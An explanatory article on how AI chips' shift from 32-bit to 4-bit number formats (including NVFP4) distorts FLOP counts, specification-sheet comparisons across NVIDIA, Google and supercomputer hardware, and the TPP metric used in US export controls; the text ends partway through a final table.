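# Counting FLOPs as AI chips move to lower-precision numbers: effects on price trends, training-compute estimates and forecasts

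## What a floating-point operation is, and how its numbers shrank from 32 bits to 4

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers stored in floating-point form, the binary version of scientific notation. Researchers measure the computation used to train an AI model in FLOP, and the speed of the chips that did the work in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Most of those chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), processors that run thousands of simple calculations at once. NVIDIA, the biggest maker of these chips, put the training of a leading model at tens to hundreds of yottaFLOP, or roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025).

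People who forecast AI progress estimate how fast the price of a FLOP is falling, or how many FLOP a laboratory could afford in some future year. But the definition of a FLOP doesn't specify how precisely the computer writes its numbers. Until about 2016, AI work mostly used 32-bit numbers (a bit is a single 0 or 1). Current chips also calculate with 16, 8 and 4 bits, and multiplying two 4-bit numbers counts as one FLOP, just as multiplying two 32-bit numbers does.

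### Sign, exponent and mantissa

Take the number 5.3. In binary scientific notation it is +1.325 × 2². A computer stores the plus sign, the power 2 and the fraction .325 in separate fields, which engineers call the sign, the exponent and the mantissa. The leading 1 needs no space, because nearly every number in the format begins with it. Here is 5.3 in five formats:

| Format | Sign | Exponent | Mantissa | Value the computer holds |
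|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0 | 10000001 | 01010011001100110011010 | 5.3000002 |
| FP16 | 0 | 10001 | 0101001101 | 5.3008 |
| BF16 | 0 | 10000001 | 0101010 | 5.3125 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 0 | 1001 | 011 | 5.5 |
| FP4 | 0 | 11 | 1 | 6 |

In the FP32 row, the exponent field is 129, and subtracting the format's fixed offset of 127 gives an exponent of 2. The 23 mantissa bits count in steps of 1/8,388,608. No whole number of those steps equals exactly .325, so even FP32 stores 5.3 with a slight error. FP4 has only 16 bit patterns, which represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. Since 5.3 lies between 4 and 6, it rounds to 6.

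A format's exponent bits determine its range, and its mantissa bits determine its precision (Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues, *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications*, 2024). The table below gives both. Its limits for FP32, FP16 and BF16 come from *Half Precision Arithmetic fp16 Versus bfloat16* (Higham, 2018), and those for FP8 come from *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022).

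| Format | Bits (sign + exponent + mantissa) | Largest value | Smallest value at full precision | Gap just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 + 8 + 23 = 32 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.00000012 |
| TF32 | 1 + 8 + 10 = 19 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 1 + 8 + 7 = 16 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.0078 |
| FP16 | 1 + 5 + 10 = 16 | 65,504 | 0.000061 | 0.00098 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1 + 5 + 2 = 8 | 57,344 | 0.000061 | 0.25 |
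| FP8 (E4M3) | 1 + 4 + 3 = 8 | 448 | 0.016 | 0.125 |
| FP4 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 6 | 1 | 0.5 |

The gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at every power of two, so large numbers are far apart. Higham's *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic?* (2020) gives the example of 65,280, 65,536 and 66,048, which are consecutive in BF16.

FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits but divide them differently between range and precision. Google's AI researchers designed BF16 (the B stands for Brain, their group's name) to keep the whole range of FP32 while using fewer digits, because rounding harms a neural network less than numbers outside the format's range do. The two FP8 formats, E4M3 and E5M2, differ in the same way. Micikevicius and colleagues recommend E4M3 for a model's weights (the numbers it learns) and activations (the intermediate results passed between layers). They recommend E5M2, which has more range, for gradients,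 the corrections to the weights calculated during training. E4M3 has so little range that its designers gave up the codes for infinity to raise its largest value from 240 to 448.

Unlike the other formats, TF32 is used only inside NVIDIA's matrix circuits, not to store data. In this mode, the circuits take FP32 inputs, round them to 19 bits just before multiplying, and add up the products in FP32.

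### Why narrower numbers run faster

Multiplying two floating-point numbers requires multiplying their mantissas. As in long multiplication on paper, every digit of one mantissa is multiplied by every digit of the other, so the circuit grows with the square of the mantissa's length. A format with M mantissa bits needs (M + 1) × (M + 1) full adders, small circuits that each add single bits. Dean's *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019) gives 576 adders for FP32, 121 for FP16 and 64 for BF16. The same formula gives 16 for the E4M3 version of FP8 and 4 for FP4. A chip designer can therefore fit many more lower-precision multipliers into the same area and power budget.

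The adder array shrinks sixteenfold from BF16 to FP4, but NVIDIA's Blackwell chips run FP4 only four to six times as fast as BF16, depending on the version. This is presumably because the rest of the circuit, which handles exponents and sums, shrinks much less.

Chips spend a good part of their time and energy fetching data from memory and sending it to other chips. Lower-precision numbers reduce this work, since a 16-bit number has half as many bits to move as a 32-bit one. TF32 reduces the precision of the multiplication but leaves the data at 32 bits. When NVIDIA compared its 2020 chip using TF32 with its 2017 chip using FP32, the theoretical speed of matrix arithmetic was 10 times higher, but whole training jobs ran 2 to 6 times faster. Part of the gap came from memory traffic that had not changed, and part from layers that do no matrix multiplication.

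### What goes wrong

Training changes weights in many tiny steps, which lower-precision formats can lose to rounding. In BF16, for example, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 gives 1.001, which rounds back to 1, so a thousand such steps leave the weight at 1 when they should double it. The usual remedy, described in NVIDIA's documentation for its Transformer Engine software, is to keep a master copy of the weights in FP32. The software makes lower-precision copies for the compute-intensive arithmetic and applies the small steps to the master copy.

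Numbers outside a format's range cause a different kind of failure. A result of 90,000 is too large for FP16, so the hardware writes infinity instead, and later calculations that use it go wrong too. A gradient of 0.00000001 is too small for FP16 and becomes zero. Programmers deal with both problems by scaling, which means multiplying a set of numbers by a factor that brings them into the format's range, then dividing by the same factor afterwards.

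Scaling is close to unavoidable with 8 bits, and one scaling factor for the whole model may not be enough. Micikevicius and colleagues took a language model with 1.3 billion weights, trained in BF16, and converted it to E4M3 using the same factor for every tensor (an array of numbers, such as the weights of one layer). Several factors worked when they converted only the inputs to matrix multiplications, but none worked when they also converted the data that passes between layers. With one of those factors, the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 12.59, compared with 10.19 for the original. They also set values that were still too large after scaling to the format's maximum, which is called saturation. FP16 training normally skips a whole update when a value overflows, but in FP8 that would happen far too often.

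### One scale for sixteen values

Even one scale factor per tensor is too coarse for 4-bit numbers, because a single layer mixes large and small numbers and FP4 can represent few distinct values. NVFP4, the format NVIDIA introduced with its Blackwell chips, therefore gives each block of 16 neighbouring values its own scale. NVIDIA's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference* gives the formula as x = x_q × s, where x_q is the 4-bit value and s is the scale that all 16 share.

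Suppose the largest value in a block is 0.12 and three of the others are 0.053, −0.031 and 0.004. In plain FP4 all four would round to zero, since its smallest positive value is 0.5. The formulas in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* handle them as follows.

1. Find the largest absolute value in the whole tensor, say 1.2, and compute 6 × 448 / 1.2 = 2,240. Here 6 is the largest FP4 value and 448 the largest E4M3 value. The software keeps the inverse of 2,240 in FP32, once per tensor.
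2. Divide the block's own largest value by 6, which gives 0.02. With this scale 0.12 would land exactly on 6.
3. Multiply 0.02 by 2,240 to get 44.8, and store that in E4M3, where the nearest value is 44. The block's working scale is then 44 / 2,240, or about 0.0196.
4. Divide each value by 0.0196 and round to the nearest FP4 number. The four values become 6, 3, −1.5 and 0.

Multiplying them back gives 0.118, 0.059, −0.029 and 0. The largest value is off by 2%, the middle two by 11% and 5%, and the smallest is rounded to zero. The tensor-wide number in the first step is needed because E4M3 has little range, and a block of very small weights would otherwise need a scale too small for E4M3 to hold.

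Each NVFP4 block uses 16 × 4 bits plus 8 bits for the scale, so each value takes 4.5 bits on average. An older 4-bit format, MXFP4, shares one scale among 32 values and allows only powers of two as scales. In the example, MXFP4 would have to round the scale from 0.02 up to 1/32. No value in the block would then reach 6, the largest FP4 number, so part of the format's small set of values would go unused. NVFP4 did better than MXFP4 in NVIDIA's own training tests, although specification sheets list both as FP4.

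### Multiply-accumulate and the tensor core

Almost all the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying each layer's inputs by weights and adding up the products. Each step, called a multiply-accumulate or multiply-add, multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. It counts as two FLOP, one for the multiplication and one for the addition. Modern chips do both in a single instruction with a single rounding at the end (a fused multiply-add), but this still counts as two FLOP.

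A general core, which can run any sort of arithmetic, completes one multiply-add per clock cycle. In 2017 NVIDIA added tensor cores, which only multiply small matrices. The first version computed D = A × B + C in one cycle, where all four are 4 × 4 grids of numbers. To fill the top left cell of D, the circuit multiplies the four numbers in the first row of A by the four in the first column of B, then adds the products to the number in the top left cell of C, which takes four multiply-adds. D has 16 cells, so a tensor core does 64 multiply-adds, or 128 FLOP, per cycle, compared with 2 FLOP for a general core. The inputs are in FP16, and the circuit keeps the products at full precision and can sum them in FP32, which limits rounding error. For NVFP4 inputs, later tensor cores also multiply each partial sum by the two blocks' scales before adding it to the total.

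Multiply-adds are easily confused with single FLOP, which causes a factor-of-two error separate from any effect of number format. NVIDIA's introduction to tensor cores uses "operations" for both. It gives each core 64 operations per clock, meaning multiply-adds, but gives a group of eight cores 1,024, which counts each multiply and each add separately (8 × 64 × 2).

### Hardware support, year by year

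*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) dates the main steps for NVIDIA's data-centre chips as follows.

| Year | Chip generation | New hardware support |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Pascal | FP16 in the general cores |
| 2017 | Volta | Tensor cores, with FP16 inputs |
| 2020 | Ampere | BF16 and TF32; tensor cores four times as large |
| 2022 | Hopper | FP8 |
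| 2024 | Blackwell | FP6 and FP4, including NVFP4 |

These are NVIDIA's dates. Google used BF16 in the second and third generations of its own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit, years before NVIDIA supported it. The year a format reached the hardware is also not the year developers switched to it. Before 2016, a GPU could run FP16 only through slower software emulation. In 2022, Micikevicius and colleagues simulated FP8 by rounding the inputs to 8 bits and then multiplying in 16. Adoption of 4-bit training is further behind. NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-weight model mostly in NVFP4 in 2025, but *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), which compares the current recipes, covers only medium-scale models and leaves larger production runs to future work.

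### Mixed precision

No large training run uses one narrow format throughout. Instead, engineers use mixed precision, running the big matrix multiplications in a narrow format and the numerically sensitive steps in a wider one. In NVIDIA's software, the linear layers, where inputs meet weights, run in FP8 or NVFP4. Attention, the step that relates words to one another, runs in 16 or 32 bits by default, and some operations always run in FP32. NVIDIA's Hopper chips can also switch individual layers between FP8 and 16 bits during training.

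Even in a "4-bit" training run of the 12-billion-weight model, many numbers stayed in wider formats. Training broke down when NVIDIA's researchers put every linear layer in FP4, so they kept the first two and the last eight of the model's 62 blocks in BF16, about 16% of its linear layers. They also held the master weights and gradients in FP32. If all the linear layers were the same size and ran at their rated speeds, with FP4 four times as fast as BF16, they would take 0.84/4 + 0.16 = 0.37 of the time they need in BF16 alone. That is a 2.7-times speed-up, with the BF16 layers taking about 43% of the remaining time.

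Anyone who forecasts AI progress in FLOP assumes a fixed unit, but the unit has changed considerably over the past decade. NVIDIA rates the same chip, Blackwell Ultra, three times higher in NVFP4 than in FP8. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticize a similar change of format in "Huang's law", the claim, named after NVIDIA's chief executive, that GPUs improve at AI work much faster than ordinary chips used to. The law's figures start in FP16 and end in FP4, and they show nearly double the progress that Del Sozzo and colleagues find. Price trends, training-compute estimates and the hardware inputs to forecasts can jump in the same way, and analysts then need to work out how much of the jump comes from the counting method and how much is a real gain in useful computation.

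## Reading a chip's specification sheet

NVIDIA's data sheet for the H100, a data-centre GPU announced in 2022, lists eight speeds for the chip, from 34 to 3,958 TFLOP/s (teraFLOP/s, or trillions of operations per second). All eight are peak throughput, the most the chip could do if its circuits never had to wait for data. Real jobs reach only part of the peak, but the choice among the eight figures matters more, because it can change the quoted speed of an H100 more than a hundredfold.

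Five questions pin a quoted figure down.

1. Which number format is it in? On the H100's tensor cores, halving the bits doubles the speed.
2. Does it describe general cores or tensor cores? In the same format, the H100's tensor cores are about seven times as fast.
3. Is it dense or sparse? A dense figure counts the operations the chip performs. A sparse figure assumes that half the values are zero and also counts the operations the chip skips, which usually doubles the number.
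4. How many chips does it cover? It may be one GPU, a board with two, a rack with 72 or a cluster with thousands.
5. Is it meant for training or for inference, which is the running of a finished model? Makers tend to quote inference in the narrowest format, and often with sparsity.

### The H100, row by row

For the formats used in AI, from TF32 down to FP8, the data sheet lists only the tensor cores' sparse speeds, marked with a star. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a specification page from a university computing service, explains that the starred speeds are halved without sparsity. Glenn Lockwood's reference notes on supercomputing hardware list dense and sparse speeds side by side. They also include the general cores' FP16 speed, which the data sheet omits.

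| Format | Circuits | Dense (TFLOP/s) | Sparse (TFLOP/s) | Dense speed relative to FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | General cores | 67 | – | 1 |
| FP16 | General cores | 134 | – | 2 |
| TF32 | Tensor cores | 495 | 989 | 7.4 |
| FP16 or BF16 | Tensor cores | 989 | 1,979 | 14.8 |
| FP8 | Tensor cores | 1,979 | 3,958 | 29.6 |

Two of the numbers appear twice, so with no format given, 989 TFLOP/s could be dense FP16 or sparse TF32, and 1,979 TFLOP/s could be dense FP8 or sparse FP16.

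The dense column grows about 30-fold from top to bottom. Going from FP32 on the general cores to TF32 on the tensor cores gives a factor of 495 / 67 = 7.4, and going from TF32 to FP8 on the tensor cores gives 1,979 / 495 = 4. The 7.4 comes from the tensor cores, even though TF32 is narrower than FP32, because the tensor cores are also 989 / 134 = 7.4 times as fast as the general cores when both run FP16. The 4 comes from halving the bits twice, from 32 to 16 and from 16 to 8.

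The 7.4 ratio follows from the chip's design. The H100 has 16,896 general cores and 528 tensor cores. In FP16, a general core does two multiply-adds per clock cycle, or 4 FLOP. A tensor core does 1,024 FLOP per cycle, twice as many as the 2020 version. Together, the general cores do 67,584 FLOP per cycle and the tensor cores do 540,672, eight times as many. The published speeds imply that the general cores run at 1.98 billion cycles per second and the tensor cores at 1.83 billion, which lowers the ratio from 8 to 7.4.

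Mixing speeds from the two kinds of core in one series can produce a false jump. The research institute Epoch AI publishes a table of chip speeds with separate columns for FP16 and tensor-core FP16. In the plain FP16 column, speed rises 17-fold in one generation, from 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the H100 to 2.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for its successor, the B200. In the tensor-core column, it rises 2.2-fold. The B200 has the same value in both columns, so its plain FP16 entry is almost certainly a tensor-core speed.

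The marketing text on NVIDIA's H100 product page is similarly misleading. It advertises one petaFLOP/s (PFLOP/s, or 1,000 TFLOP/s) of "single-precision" matrix multiplication. Single precision usually means FP32, but the figure is the sparse TF32 speed of 989 TFLOP/s, about 15 times the chip's FP32 speed.

The name H100 also covers more than one product. All the figures above are for the SXM version, which sits on a special server board. The version on a standard PCIe card does 1,513 TFLOP/s in dense FP8, about three quarters of the SXM version's rate.

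### Sparse figures and a missing factor of two

Sparsity on the H100 works on groups of four weights. If a developer has set two weights in each group to zero, the tensor core skips those two and finishes the group in half the time. NVIDIA counts this as four multiply-adds, although the chip did only two. The speedup is useful only if the developer can set half of a model's weights to zero in this pattern without making the model much worse. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis writes that "no one uses" this kind of sparsity and treats the dense figure as the real one.

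The doubled figures still get into research. On its page about number formats, Epoch AI states that the H100 is 59 times faster in INT8 than in FP32. INT8 is a format for 8-bit whole numbers, and the H100 runs it at the same speed as FP8. But the table below that statement lists 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for the H100 in INT8 and 6.7 × 10¹³ in FP32, a ratio of 30.

NVIDIA's data sheet explains the difference. It lists an INT8 speed of 3,958, with a star marking it as the sparse figure, which is 59.1 times the FP32 speed of 67. The dense INT8 speed of 1,979 gives a ratio of 29.5. So the sentence almost certainly uses the sparse speed, and the table the dense one. Epoch AI's broader point still holds. Across the chips it tracks, tensor-core INT8 is about 13 times as fast as FP32 on average, so the H100 is well above average even at 30 times.

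Using the H100's sparse FP8 figure instead of the dense one doubles a cluster's estimated peak computing power. For 100,000 H100s, the estimate rises from 2 × 10²⁰ to 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

### Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra

The next two NVIDIA chips are a good test of the first question because their speeds match in almost every format but one. NVIDIA sells Blackwell in the GB200 NVL72 rack and Blackwell Ultra in the GB300 NVL72, each with 72 GPUs. The table gives speeds per GPU in PFLOP/s, taken from NVIDIA's comparison of the Hopper and Blackwell chips and its GB200, GB300 and Rubin pages. Rack totals are divided by 72, and sparse ones are halved where needed.

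| Format | H100 | Blackwell (GB200) | Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, general cores | 0.067 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| TF32, dense | 0.49 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2 |
| FP16 or BF16, dense | 0.99 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| FP8, dense | 1.98 | 5 | 5 | 17.5 |
| NVFP4, dense | – | 10 | 15 | 35 |
| NVFP4, sparse | – | 20 | 20 | 50 |

Blackwell Ultra is no faster than Blackwell in 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, but it is 50% faster in dense NVFP4. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, the Ultra's improvement is in FP4 and memory. The effect on a price trend depends on which row of the specification sheet the analyst follows.

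The 50% gain comes from a real change to the circuits. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* (2025) reported that NVIDIA redesigned the tensor cores around NVFP4 and gave up speed elsewhere. The loss was largest in INT8, for which NVIDIA rates the GB200 rack at 720 petaoperations per second and the GB300 rack at 24. In a price series based on INT8, the newer chip would look 30 times worse.

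Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra both reach 20 PFLOP/s in sparse NVFP4, so the sparse figures don't show the improvement. Halving the sparse figure gives the correct dense figure for Blackwell, 10 PFLOP/s, but Blackwell Ultra's dense figure is 15 PFLOP/s. It is safer to look up the dense figure, and to halve the sparse one only when the maker doesn't publish a dense figure.

NVIDIA's rack pages are easy to misread. The GB200 page lists NVFP4 speed as "1,440 | 720" PFLOP/s, with the sparse figure first, while the comparison of chips puts the dense figure first. The FP8 row on the GB200 page has a single number, also 720. Dividing 720 by the rack's 72 GPUs gives 10 PFLOP/s per GPU, which is the dense speed in NVFP4 but the sparse speed in FP8. A reader who matches the two 720s could conclude that 4-bit arithmetic is no faster than 8-bit, but it is twice as fast when both figures are dense or both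 are sparse.

### Rubin's two headline numbers

For Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, NVIDIA publishes two NVFP4 figures per GPU, 50 PFLOP/s for inference and 35 PFLOP/s for training. Its footnotes mark the inference figure as sparse and the training figure as dense. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* describes the 50 PFLOP/s as the headline figure, so it is the one most likely to appear in a news story or forecast.

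Rubin's sparsity differs from the H100's. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the hardware skips values close to zero as the model runs, and developers turn the feature on with a software flag. NVIDIA said at the conference that most models need no changes, and showed benchmark results in which sparse runs scored close to dense ones. If outside users find the same, Rubin's figure of 50 will be more useful in practice than the H100's 3,958. So far the evidence comes from NVIDIA, and ServeTheHome described one demonstration, a pair of nearly identical generated portraits, as a single handpicked data point.

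For training, the 35 PFLOP/s figure applies only to work done in NVFP4. The same Rubin GPU peaks at 17.5 PFLOP/s in FP8 and 4 in BF16. If a laboratory trains in BF16, an analyst who multiplied its chip count by 50 PFLOP/s would overstate its peak by a factor of 12.5.

The speedup from Blackwell Ultra to Rubin varies just as much by format. It is 1.6-fold in BF16, 2.3-fold in dense NVFP4 and 3.5-fold in FP8. Halving the bits usually doubles a chip's speed, but Rubin is 4.4 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16. NVIDIA has put most of Rubin's new capacity into the lower-precision formats.

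Comparing two rack pages directly can make the faster rack look slower. NVIDIA lists a dense figure of 288 PFLOP/s in 16-bit formats for the Rubin rack and a sparse figure of 360 PFLOP/s for the older GB300 rack, so Rubin looks 20% slower. The GB300 rack's dense figure is 72 GPUs × 2.5 PFLOP/s = 180 PFLOP/s, which makes Rubin 60% faster.

### Counting chips

A total for a group of chips is easy to mistake for the speed of one. "GB200" is the name of a board with two Blackwell GPUs and an ordinary processor, so a figure of 20 PFLOP/s might be the dense NVFP4 speed of the board or the sparse speed of one GPU. For Rubin, NVIDIA publishes figures for one GPU, a board of two, a rack of 72 and a 100-megawatt site with 40,000. The site's sparse NVFP4 speed is 2 zettaFLOP/s (2 × 10²¹ operations per second). At the 2026 conference, NVIDIA showed that number beside a diagram of a single Rubin chip,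 and ServeTheHome warned its readers that the number was for a whole site.

The number of GPUs in a rack depends on whether packages or dies are counted. Each Rubin package contains two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. SemiAnalysis reported that NVIDIA would count dies instead of packages from Rubin onwards, and the rack's planned name was NVL144. Lockwood notes that NVIDIA was still using NVL72 at a trade show in January 2026. Under either name, the rack has 72 packages and 3.6 exaFLOP/s of sparse NVFP4 (an exaFLOP/s is 1,000 PFLOP/s). Dividing by 144 instead of 72 would halve the apparent speed of a GPU.

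Two figures in the same format can still mislead if the machines differ in size. Tom's Hardware's *Google deploys new Axion CPUs and seventh-gen Ironwood TPU* compared a pod, or linked cluster, of Ironwood chips, the 2025 generation of Google's TPU, with NVIDIA's GB300 rack. In dense FP8, the pod reaches 42.5 exaFLOP/s and the rack 0.36, a 118-fold difference. But the pod has 9,216 chips, while the rack has 72 Blackwell Ultra chips. Each Ironwood chip does 4.6 PFLOP/s and each Blackwell Ultra does 5, so NVIDIA's chip is slightly faster.

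### An AI cluster against a supercomputer

The best-known mistake of this kind came in April 2025, when Google's *Ironwood* (2025) announcement claimed that the same pod had more than 24 times the computing power of El Capitan, then the world's fastest supercomputer. Google got this figure by dividing the pod's 42.5 exaFLOP/s by El Capitan's 1.7.

The pod's figure is in FP8 and El Capitan's is in FP64, the 64-bit format that scientific simulations normally need, as Data Center Dynamics' *Google unveils seventh generation TPU Ironwood* (2025) pointed out. Google's post mentions FP8 only in its chart captions. The pod's figure is also a theoretical peak, while El Capitan's is a measured score on Linpack, a test in which the machine solves a huge system of equations.

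El Capitan also runs on AI accelerators, made by AMD, that can do low-precision arithmetic. TechRadar's *Google says that its AI behemoth is 24x faster* reported a like-for-like comparison by analyst Timothy Prickett Morgan. The pod's 16-bit figure below comes from The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* (2025).

| Speed in exaFLOP/s | Ironwood pod | El Capitan | Pod ÷ El Capitan |
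|---|---|---|---|
| Google's comparison | 42.5 (FP8, peak) | 1.7 (FP64, measured) | 24 |
| FP8, peak | 42.5 | 87.4 | 0.49 |
| 16-bit, peak | 21.3 | 43.7 | 0.49 |

When both are measured by peak FP8 performance, El Capitan is about twice as fast as the pod. The original comparison was therefore off by a factor of about 50, which is the ratio between El Capitan's FP8 peak and its published FP64 score.

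Google compared the Ironwood pod's FP8 speed with El Capitan's 64-bit speed, but a buyer who cares about AI work would want El Capitan's FP8 speed too. The figure of 42.5 exaflops is a fair description of the pod for AI work, and Google could reasonably argue that Ironwood exists to run AI models, which don't need 64-bit numbers. R&D World agrees that AI algorithms often tolerate small numerical errors, but still calls the comparison "fundamentally misleading".

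NVIDIA's page for the GB200 rack can cause the same confusion, although it doesn't name a rival, because it calls the rack "an exascale computer". In supercomputing, exascale normally means 10¹⁸ operations per second in FP64. The rack exceeds that rate only in 4-bit arithmetic with sparsity, where it reaches 1.44 exaFLOP/s. Its FP64 peak is 0.00288 exaFLOP/s, one five-hundredth as much, so it would take about 600 racks to match El Capitan's measured score.

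## Choosing a common unit for chips and clusters

Comparing the Ironwood pod and El Capitan in FP8 showed which was faster, but two machines don't always share a format. The H100 has no 4-bit tensor cores, and a company's stock may include chips from NVIDIA, Google and Amazon. In such cases, analysts convert every chip to a common unit. Four units are in general use, each based on an assumption about how much an operation should count.

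| Unit | Assumption | Value for one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in the chip's fastest format | An operation is worth the same at any width | 1,979 TFLOP/s (FP8) |
| Operations in one fixed format | The work runs in that format on every chip | 67 TFLOP/s (FP32, general cores) or 989 (FP16, tensor cores) |
| Total Processing Performance (TPP), or operations times bits | An operation's worth is proportional to its bits | About 15,800 |
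| H100 equivalents | Same as the unit behind the conversion | 1 |

### Fastest format or fixed format

Chipmakers usually count operations in the fastest format for their headline claims. The 2024 version of Huang's law, for example, shows a 1,000-fold gain over eight years, from 19 TFLOP/s in FP16 to 20,000 TFLOP/s in sparse FP4. Del Sozzo and colleagues object most strongly to using such a series for forecasts. Even if FP4 operations were as useful as FP16 ones, chipmakers can go from 16 bits to 4 only once, so the trend can't continue.

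A fixed format avoids that problem, but the result depends on the format chosen. From the H100 to Blackwell, speed rises 1.2-fold in FP32 on the general cores and 2.5-fold in FP16 on the tensor cores. From Blackwell to Blackwell Ultra, speed doesn't rise in either format, and the comparison omits the 4-bit gain. A fixed format also becomes outdated when developers switch to another. An analyst who rates Rubin in BF16 records 4 PFLOP/s, while a laboratory that trains in FP8 has a peak of 17.5 PFLOP/s.

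US export rules use fixed number formats in one place, the definition of a supercomputer. The accounting firm KPMG's summary of the October 2022 rule quotes this definition as a system with at least 100 PFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic or 200 PFLOP/s in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. About 3,000 H100s would reach the 32-bit limit on their general cores. The two limits treat one 64-bit operation as equal to two 32-bit ones, since 100 × 64 = 200 × 32. TPP also halves an operation's weight when its bit length halves, and extends this down to 16, 8 and 4 bits.

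### TPP in the US export rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, uses this formula for chips:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × b

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions, and b is the number of bits in the format. A multiply-accumulate counts as two FLOP, so for floating-point formats TPP is the dense speed in TFLOP/s times the bit width. If TPP differs between formats, the highest value is used. Speedups from sparsity don't count.

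| H100 circuits and format | Dense TFLOP/s | Bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| General cores, FP32 | 67 | 32 | 2,144 |
| General cores, FP16 | 134 | 16 | 2,144 |
| Tensor cores, FP16 or BF16 | 989 | 16 | 15,824 |
| Tensor cores, FP8 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |

Within one kind of core, the H100's TPP is the same in every format, because the chip's speed doubles each time the number of bits halves. TPP differs 7.4-fold between the two kinds of core. For TF32, TPP is 15,840 if b is the 32 bits of the stored inputs, but 9,405 if b is the 19 bits that the circuit multiplies.

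In October 2022, the bureau created a category of controlled chips called 3A090. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, it covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 and links to other chips that carried at least 600 gigabytes per second. The H100's TPP was more than three times that threshold, but the chip would not have been controlled if only its general cores had been counted.

NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 for the Chinese market. It slowed the links and left the AI arithmetic almost untouched, so the H800 had the H100's TPP and was still legal to sell. A year later the bureau closed that route. In the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it deleted the old criteria and put two simpler paragraphs in their place. As the criteria stood in 2025, they no longer mentioned links:

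- Paragraph a covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.
- Paragraph b covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It identifies small, fast chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 stays out of paragraph a only if its area exceeds 811 square millimetres, which is close to the maximum size factories can make as a single chip.

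"The TPP threshold" is ambiguous because several limits are in force. The think tank IFP writes that the H100 and H200 exceed current thresholds by almost 10 times. That is correct for the limit of 1,600, but their TPP is only 3.3 times the limit of 4,800.

TPP also doesn't account for memory, so the bureau needed a different measure when it extended 3A090 in December 2024 to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor. It used the memory's bandwidth divided by its area (Federal Register, 2024).

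The Bureau of Industry and Security also sets quotas on the total TPP of multiple chips. The February 2025 version of its *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* lets exporters send one recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year, which is equivalent to 1,700 H100s or about 450 Blackwell Ultra GPUs. The Blackwell Ultra figure uses NVFP4 because that format gives the chip its highest TPP. If the rule used FP8 instead, the same quota would cover 672 GPUs.

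In December 2025, the US government agreed to let NVIDIA sell the H200 to approved foreign customers in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and its TPP is more than three times the 4,800 limit. The agreement changed who could buy controlled chips, but TPP remained the unit for measuring them. As of August 2026, the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile require licence applicants to state the total TPP of each item they want to export. Under the H200 policy, exporters must also show that sales to China won't reduce the chip capacity available to US customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*.

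### Is an operation worth its bits?

Under TPP, one 32-bit operation counts as two 16-bit operations or eight 4-bit ones. The adder counts of the multiplier circuits (576 for FP32, 64 for BF16 and 4 for FP4) suggest larger ratios. By that measure, an FP32 operation is worth nine BF16 operations instead of two, and a BF16 operation is worth 16 FP4 operations instead of four.

Multipliers are only part of a chip, though, and the resources needed to move data do rise in proportion to the number of bits. It is hard to say which effect is larger in a real tensor core. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that FP16 arithmetic takes less area than FP32, but that chipmakers seldom publish the design details needed for a proper analysis.

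If halving the number of bits exactly doubled a chip's speed, its TPP would be the same in every format. The table tests this by applying the formula to the published dense tensor-core speeds of four NVIDIA GPUs.

| Format | H100 | Blackwell (GB200) | Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 or BF16 | 15,800 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 64,000 |
| FP8 | 15,800 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 140,000 |
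| NVFP4 | – | 40,000 | 60,000 | 140,000 |

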